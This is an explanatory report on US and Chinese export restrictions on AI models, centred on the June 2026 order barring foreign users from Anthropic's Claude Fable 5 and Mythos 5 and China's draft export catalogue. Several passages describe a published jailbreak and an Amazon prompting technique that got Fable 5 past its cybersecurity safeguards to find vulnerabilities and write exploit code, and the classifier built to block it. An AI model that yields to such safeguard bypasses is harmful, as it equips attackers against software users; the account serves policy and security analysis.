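# When States Restrict Foreign Access to Their Own AI Models

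## How an AI model leaves a country, and what a state can restrict

An outward restriction is a limit that a state places on foreign access to AI models that its own laboratories built. Such limits are recent. Through the early 2020s, governments that wanted to slow a rival's progress in AI mostly restricted hardware, especially the advanced chips used to train and run models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Four months later China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list under which companies would need a government export licence to transfer some of the most advanced Chinese models abroad.

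The two governments were restricting slightly different things. A foreigner can use a model without having a copy of it, and can learn a good deal about how to build one with neither a copy nor access.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A large AI model is mostly a file of numbers called weights. Developers start with random numbers and adjust them over a long training run until the model's outputs are good. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of the US Congress, defines weights as numerical parameters that make some of a model's operations count more than others. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

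The file is small, even though the model is expensive to produce. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder because it takes a server full of expensive chips.

Developers give people access in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users send requests and receive answers through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). Anthropic offers Claude this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), though the large ones also have closed models. Alibaba, ByteDance and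 the start-up Z.ai each have both kinds, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Regulators who want to cover only the strongest models commonly identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is a crude proxy for ability, but a developer can calculate it without testing the model. The US Commerce Department set a threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). China's draft would instead restrict models by size, covering those with 2 trillion parameters or more, along with models that have certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026).

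These measures can give very different results for the same model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model that uses a trillion weights at a time therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token. A model with 2 trillion weights that used 50 billion at a time would need only about 5 × 10^24 operations for the same text, so it would meet the Chinese size criterion but stay far below the American threshold.

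Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers as training text. The resulting model has different weights and is usually an incomplete imitation, but distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

### The routes out

A model's abilities can cross a border in several ways, and they differ most in what a government can still do afterwards.

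| Route | Who acts | What crosses the border | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online use of a hosted model | The developer or cloud host, and the foreign user | Requests and answers | Future use, yes; answers already received, no |
| Public release of weights | The developer | Any number of copies of the weights | No |
| Licensed installation on foreign servers | The developer and a foreign customer | A known number of copies | Partly, if the customer deletes its copy |
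| Sale of the company | The owners and a foreign buyer | Control of the weights, the code and the team | Ownership, yes; knowledge, no |
| Departure of staff | The employee | Know-how | No |
| Theft | An intruder or an insider | A copy of the weights | No |
| Distillation | A foreign developer with access to the model | Answers in bulk | No |

Online use is the easiest route to close. The June order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. It disabled them for everyone, including Americans, because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. A shutdown like this stops new requests, but customers keep the software and security analysis the model has already produced for them.

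Governments can differ on whether online use counts as an export. The US order applied to use itself. The Chinese commerce ministry has taken the other view of its own draft, in answers reported by the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, so a Chinese company that serves foreigners through an API, an app or a web page exports nothing, because the model stays in China. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This is a little odd, since the device has to hold some weights. Presumably officials regard these versions as too weak to matter.

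Public release is at the other extreme. The developer can take down its own posting, but it cannot recall the copies other people have made, and it will not know who most of those people are. A government that wants to stop this route has to act before the upload. Both countries' rules reflect this. The American rule of January 2025 exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download. The Chinese draft leaves out technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. For new open-source releases, 谢 and 黄 report that the ministry plans to grant an automatic licence almost as soon as the exporter files for it.

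Installation on foreign servers falls between these two. A bank or government office abroad may want a model on machines it controls, often to keep its data in the building. The developer then supplies a copy of the weights under contract. Because the recipient is named and the location is known, a state can refuse the transfer or set conditions before it happens. If relations later worsen, the developer can demand that the customer delete the weights, but the state cannot be certain that the customer hasn't kept a second copy and continued to use it.

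Who runs the servers therefore matters. The Chinese ministry counts installing a model abroad as a technology export, but offers the automatic licence where the risk is relatively controllable, such as when a company uses its own cloud overseas. The American rule similarly let companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries move closed weights abroad without a separate authorisation, except to countries under an arms embargo. The Commerce Department would set security conditions for storing the most advanced models.

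A foreign buyer of an AI company can acquire its model weights, its source code and the people who wrote it without moving any files abroad. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times. Such an order can return the shares, but it can do much less about what the buyer's engineers have learned in the meantime. Knowledge also leaves when an employee takes a job abroad, even if they copy no documents. Their years of experience with which data helped and which training runs failed are very valuable to a competitor, and a state can hold that knowledge back only by preventing them from leaving or from sharing it.

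Unlike the other routes, theft does not involve the developer, who may not even notice it because the thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Distillation is harder to distinguish from legitimate use than theft is, because it consists of ordinary requests to a hosted model, made in large numbers to train another model on the outputs. The weights never leave the server, so a government that controls their export but leaves online use open does not prevent distillation and has to rely on the developer to spot suspicious customers.

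### Export licences and deemed exports

Both countries have turned to export law. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* describes an export licence as a government document that authorises a specific export transaction, which can involve technology as well as goods. Most American exports need no licence, but the exporter has to work out whether a particular one does by checking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

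The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so emailing a file abroad can qualify. Sending an American item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need its own licence.

The same regulation also covers deemed exports. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company that needed a licence to send a certain chip design to India would also need one to show the design to an Indian engineer in its California office, even if the engineer took nothing away. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the SLAC laboratory in California, lists reading specifications,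 conversation and hands-on training among the ways a release can happen.

The regulation covers source code, the program text that people write and read, but not object code, the version that machines execute. US permanent residents and people with "protected individual" status are exempt, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Licensing*. The regulation also has no effect unless there is a licence requirement. The two Claude models were under no export restriction before the June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

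China sorts technologies into two lists. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list, and they need a licence to export anything on the restricted list. The automatic licence is a lighter form of the restricted-list licence. The exporter still has to file, so the government learns what is leaving and who is sending it, even if it rarely intends to refuse.

### Chip controls and bans on foreign models

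Chip export controls, which often come up in the same debates, restrict the hardware that foreigners need to train and run models. Chips have to be manufactured and delivered, so a government that tightens its policy can still withhold next year's supply, whereas a single leaked copy of a model's weights is enough to make more. The rule of January 2025 covered both chips and weights, but under separate provisions, and American policy on the two has since moved in different directions. In January 2026, five months before the order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on some advanced chips. It replaced a presumption that it would deny licences with case-by-case review for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Chip controls can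 still reinforce outward restrictions, because a foreigner who obtains the weights of a very large model gains rather little without the chips to run it.

Bans on foreign models at home work in the opposite direction. A government that forbids its officials to use a foreign chatbot is worried about what it might do or what data it might collect, and withholds nothing from anyone abroad. Companies make such rules too. Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, The News International reported. For a programmer in Hangzhou, such a ban may have much the same effect as an American order to cut off Chinese users, but the user's employer or government imposes it rather than the developer's government.

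### Main events, January 2025 to October 2026

- January 2025: The US Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, then said in May that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, although Miller & Chevalier found in August 2026 that the formal repeal had still not happened.
- June 2026: The US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by 1 July it had lifted the controls, according to an Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) carried.
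- July 2026: Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent the past month in talks with leading technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.
- October 2026: China's commerce and science ministries opened for public comment a draft export catalogue that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's prohibited and restricted lists.

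## Why governments hold back models built by their own laboratories

The US government, in its letter to Anthropic, and the Chinese commerce ministry, in its answers to reporters, both gave security reasons for restricting models. Their worries range from criminals writing malware to foreign spies using the best American model, and each would justify a different restriction. Neither government admits to its other motives, such as gaining leverage in trade talks, and the evidence for those is thinner.

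### What a model adds to what is already available

Many of these arguments depend on what foreigners could do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term marginal risk for the extra harm society faces because a model is open, compared with closed models, web search or other existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that this was the right way to judge openness.

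The test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, works out how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six analyses could not show on their own that open models added risk, though they may still be right.

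Marginal risk can differ a lot between threats. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that they had used open models successfully. They rated it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to a particular person and run it on a laptop. The finding about software flaws is now out of date, but the method still works.

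The effect of restricting foreign access to a model depends on what else the excluded foreigners can get. If a foreign laboratory offers an equally good model, the restriction prevents very little.

The test gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't account for harms that nobody has thought of. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it can also approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten releases increases the risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent over the one before. Each release looks acceptable compared with the previous one, but after the tenth the risk is 63 per cent higher than it was before the first.

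### Cyberattacks and weapons

Both governments have said publicly that they worry about misuse. Some models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which used to require scarce experts. Safeguards against such use can fail, so wider access means more attackers, and they may well attack the country that built the model.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry explained revisions to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. It singled out AI that generates and mutates malicious code by itself, which attackers could use against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, according to CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry was also concerned that non-state groups might obtain such AI.

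In the American case, the worry was about one safeguard. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. Stanciuc reports that the next day a well-known figure published a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The government then told Anthropic it believed a bypass would let people use Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

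Anthropic answered that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. They thought the order could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). That is plausible because network defenders use the same models to find security holes before attackers do.

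Anthropic's answer is decent evidence about that bypass, but it doesn't show how much risk Fable 5 added. A skilled attacker with more time might have got further, and the company's caution about Mythos suggests that the abilities the safeguards restricted were unusual. The risk depends mainly on whether the safeguards would have held, which a few days of testing could not show.

Even a large risk of misuse would be a poor reason to restrict access by nationality. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, and a hospital in Spain may need the model to check its own systems.

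The argument about biological weapons has the same structure. Kapoor and colleagues noted that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the internet could too, and that a lack of information might not be what stops most attackers. They were judging the models of early 2024. A model that could guide a novice through the laboratory work would need a new comparison with the internet.

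### Rival armies and intelligence services

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the narrower argument that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the two models or obtaining them through diversion, Freifeld reports. In diversion, a harmless-looking customer passes the product on to someone else. This helps explain how a worry about a few countries could lead to a ban on all foreign nationals. If officials can't tell which customer in Singapore is a front for an intelligence service, blocking only China and Russia may not keep that service out.

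The argument for a nationality rule assumes that it would stop a foreign intelligence service, which is doubtful. Such a service could borrow an American's account more easily than almost anyone, so the rule would mostly keep out people who comply with it. The argument also assumes that the service has no good substitute. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, saw the lifting of the controls after nearly three weeks as a sign that they were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so officials may have got what they wanted.

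Diversion is a more serious problem for weights than for a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but it can't recover a diverted copy of the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors such as armies.

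Two people familiar with the ministry's talks with technology companies told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about the American model Mythos, according to The Straits Times. The authorities feared its potential to exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might deploy it against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, has said that China needs its own equivalent of Mythos.

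By itself, this fear is a reason to strengthen defences or build a rival model, since keeping Alibaba's models in China doesn't make an American one less dangerous. But the fear does give China some reason to withhold AI systems that work inside sensitive Chinese networks, because an attacker with a copy of such a system could practise against it in private. The draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

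### Technical leads, training data and trade secrets

A government may want to hold a model back even if nobody would use it in an attack, because foreign developers could distil it, study its weights or use it to speed up their own research. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, calls for preventing adversaries from free-riding on American innovation and investment. Chinese analysts told Global Times that updating the catalogue was necessary to prevent an outflow of core technologies. China's commerce ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which is consistent with either protecting a lead or applying the marginal-risk test.

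The main argument against restricting access is that it makes a rival try harder. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note, describes this dispute over American chips and computing power. Anthropic and many security hawks argue that the United States has a limited window in which to use its advantage, because AI may soon help to build much better AI. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent. Restricting models could have the same effect. Mythos has already prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although they would probably have tried anyway.

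AsiaOne reports that American companies are still ahead in AI, so protecting a lead is a stronger reason for Washington to restrict access than for Beijing. China's best case for protecting a lead probably concerns particular techniques in which its laboratories excel, rather than its models as a whole.

Another reason to keep weights at home is to protect sensitive training data. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, and anyone with the weights can search for those passages indefinitely without the developer noticing. Global Times reports that the Chinese draft would prohibit exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. This reason is sound but applies to few models, because a company that wants to sell abroad can leave the sensitive data out.

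Trade secrets are much more common, but companies already have strong reasons to guard their own. A state restriction therefore adds protection mainly when a company's interests differ from the country's, such as when its founders want to sell to a foreign buyer.

### Bargaining and retaliation

Some supporters of the Chinese draft see it as a response to other countries' actions. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that certain countries were restricting Chinese research while directly or indirectly forcing technology transfers. Cui believes adjusting the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it is aimed at any country.

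The timing of the draft makes a bargaining motive plausible. It appeared while Beijing and Washington were making progress in talks on AI safety and on notifying each other of dangerous incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that they had also recently agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Because the draft is open for comment, Beijing could soften it in return for a concession. But this evidence is only circumstantial, and the move could easily backfire. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

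Leverage also requires the other side to want the product. The Straits Times reports that some American experts want their government to regulate the use of Chinese models. Washington might therefore offer little in return for continued access, even though American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models would want to keep using them.

There is some reason to suspect that the American government wanted leverage over Anthropic itself. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist, according to Freifeld. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that, after the June order, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the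 government's trust. Yet a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. The earlier quarrel makes a punitive motive plausible, but a newly published jailbreak would also explain why officials changed their minds within days.

### Keeping AI under human control

The Chinese ministry also said it wanted to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but did not explain how export licences would help. Perhaps officials think that the more people have a powerful model, the more likely someone is to run it carelessly. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes loss of control worse than keeping them closed does. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced their framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

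Another argument concerns competition between developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where openness mostly means promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every developer has these, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

A developer in a close race can lose its lead by being cautious. Bostrom imagines a system whose control mechanism needs six more months of work after everything else is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do that work and still be first, but one that is a month ahead can't unless its competitors wait too, and in a large group at least one of them probably won't. The same problem arises if making a system safe also makes it slower.

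Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. It also lets outside researchers work on safety, and they may be less prone to wishful thinking about a project than the people building it. Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately, though his conclusions were tentative. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good. Sharing code and science looked more harmful shortly before very advanced AI arrives than long before, when the ideas would have time to spread anyway.

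Arguments about AI races support outward restrictions less than one might expect. A laboratory can pause only if it leads its closest competitor, and Anthropic's may well be another American company, which an order against foreigners would not slow. Barring foreigners from a hosted model also leaves them free to use published code and science. Bostrom argued that developers have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even when someone else wins. Foreign developers who lose access to the best models will reasonably expect not to share in those benefits.

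The argument is stronger if a government also slows its own laboratories. In a version that Rhodium Group describes, if AI that builds better AI is dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, the United States can safely impose them only if China slows down too.

### The case for letting models spread

Holding a model back has disadvantages for the country that built it. Foreign customers bring in revenue, which helps pay for the next model, and some of them come to depend on the supplier. If enough people build on a country's models, its technical standards may become the global standards.

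The Trump administration adopted much of this case in July 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasted its policy with the Biden administration's heavy reliance on restricting chip exports. *America's AI Action Plan* called for promoting the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide. Failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that made countries turn to America's rivals, according to a passage in PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. An accompanying order told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, whose support would include loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

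The plan also supported open weights. Its text, which the AGORA archive lists as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives practical reasons: start-ups can use an open model without depending on a closed provider, and many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to one. Open models could also become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". But some in the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

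Open weights make foreign users less dependent on the country that built the model. A foreign company that builds on a hosted American model can lose access overnight, as many did in June 2026. Downloading an open-weight model carries much less risk, so foreign companies may be more willing to adopt one, but the country that built it then has less power over them. Foreign governments notice this difference. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the plan's support for American open-source AI as a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain.

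Outsiders can also improve a model with open weights, for instance by adapting it to languages its developer neglected. How much the developer gains from this work is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally don't see the user feedback and logs that help closed developers improve theirs, and that heavy customisation splits users among many versions.

Beijing makes a similar case, with more emphasis on poorer countries. The commerce ministry said it wanted to encourage open source and support AI capacity in the global South, CCTV News reports. It promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. China also has a commercial reason to limit its restrictions, since low prices and improving abilities have won its models many users abroad.

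Officials in Washington continued to favour open models after the June order. In August the White House told companies about a voluntary government review of advanced models that would exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the review would cover closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that an open model that made a breakthrough might have to be included later. The exemption is strange if misuse is the only concern, because nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous. It makes more sense if officials think that American open models are well behind the closed ones, or want the open models to spread.

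### Everyone abroad, or only some recipients

Few of the reasons for restriction justify treating all foreigners alike.

| Reason | Whom it justifies restricting |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack or weapons misuse | Users whom nobody has vetted, at home as well as abroad |
| Rival armies and intelligence services | Particular states and their likely fronts; everyone abroad only if diversion is very hard to detect |
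| A technical lead | Foreign developers able to compete, and customers who might pass the model on to them |
| Sensitive training data | Everyone abroad, and most people at home |
| Trade secrets | Competitors in any country |
| Bargaining power | The country whose concession the government wants |
| Human control of AI | Any developer or user likely to be careless, in any country |

Sensitive data is the clearest reason to exclude everyone abroad. Diversion can be another, but only where the supplier cannot reliably check who is using the model. Concerns about misuse and human control apply to citizens too, so a government that restricts only foreigners on those grounds needs a further argument, for example that its police can catch offenders at home but not abroad.

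A government can at least try to draw these distinctions when a model is hosted or a known customer installs a copy, but not once the model is released publicly. Tse and colleagues note that a single release exposes the model to everyone from ordinary users to well-resourced attackers, with no way to exclude some of them. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model from one foreign army therefore has to stop its own citizens from downloading it too.

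Developers can put off that choice by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more users got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives defenders a head start that lasts until the developer publishes the weights.

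## Barring foreign users from a hosted model: the US order of June 2026

Anthropic had also staged its release, although it never planned to publish the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. These partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which already extended well beyond the United States. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list of countries that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

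### The letter of 12 June

The dispute started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) lists a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, among the reported causes of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

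The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments first, so the requirement takes effect at once. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

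Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could apply through BIS's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

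Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Freifeld, whose agency had also seen a copy, reported the warning about military intelligence. Lutnick probably stated the legal test without giving the facts behind it, which would make both reports right. Anthropic complained on the day of the order that it had received no specific details.

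Anthropic told the public that the order covered foreign nationals, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5. But the letter also covered every destination abroad, so Anthropic would apparently have needed a licence to serve an American on a business trip to Paris.

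To comply without blocking everyone, the company would have had to know each user's location and legal status. It could not check these in real time, and Stanciuc notes that Fable 5 ran on a cloud service that many customers shared, which made it impractical to block only some of them. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

### How the government eased the order

Anthropic's staff held online meetings with officials over the next few days and went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, later met Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns.

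On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

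This rule was much more practical. A power company on the list could let its Indian analysts use Mythos 5 without Anthropic having to check anyone's nationality. In principle, Anthropic could also have served an unlisted American company as long as no foreign person there used the model, but it could hardly have verified that.

A trusted-partner tier doesn't always require an export order. On the same day, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and described the limit as a short-term step.

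For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also tested how much the bypass added to what other models could already do. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. These results support Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but they concern only one report, and the company had an obvious interest in the outcome. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's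 own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led to the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It agreed to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

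None of these remedies depended on nationality. The new classifier blocks the same requests whether they come from the United States or abroad. In practice, the rule against foreign users took Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had changed the model for everyone. An order to suspend the model could have done this more directly.

### Who can use Mythos now

Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved four days earlier. It was still coordinating with officials on access for the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company was restoring access to both models, and Anthropic posted an update that day to the same effect. These accounts are right about the export controls but misleading about who could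 use Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so there was no general access to restore. A bank in Paris could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but a Glasswing partner there might still have been waiting for Mythos 5. No licence requirement applied by then, and the remaining limit came from Anthropic's own programme and its understanding with the government.

Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build the model into other companies' security products. Claude Enterprise customers could also run it inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. This gave them much of the defensive benefit without letting them prompt Mythos freely. The next version, Mythos 5.1, again went first to a small set of vetted organisations. In the United Arab Emirates, tbreak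 found that paying customers could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was much harder to get.

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is open to vetted organisations through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not require applicants to be American. A security team at a Spanish or Japanese company can therefore apply if Anthropic offers its services in that country, but Anthropic does not have to accept it. Other foreign customers can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its most dangerous abilities.

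### Is using a hosted model an export?

No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

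American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. When someone in Madrid sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, they receive an answer, but the weights and source code stay on the server. To treat this as an export, the government has to explain which of the three categories the user received.

For years, BIS would probably not have treated foreign use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the June letter went out, according to Mayer Brown.

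The deemed-export rule does not solve the problem, because it applies only if the provider releases technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access reveals nothing. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release either. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code.

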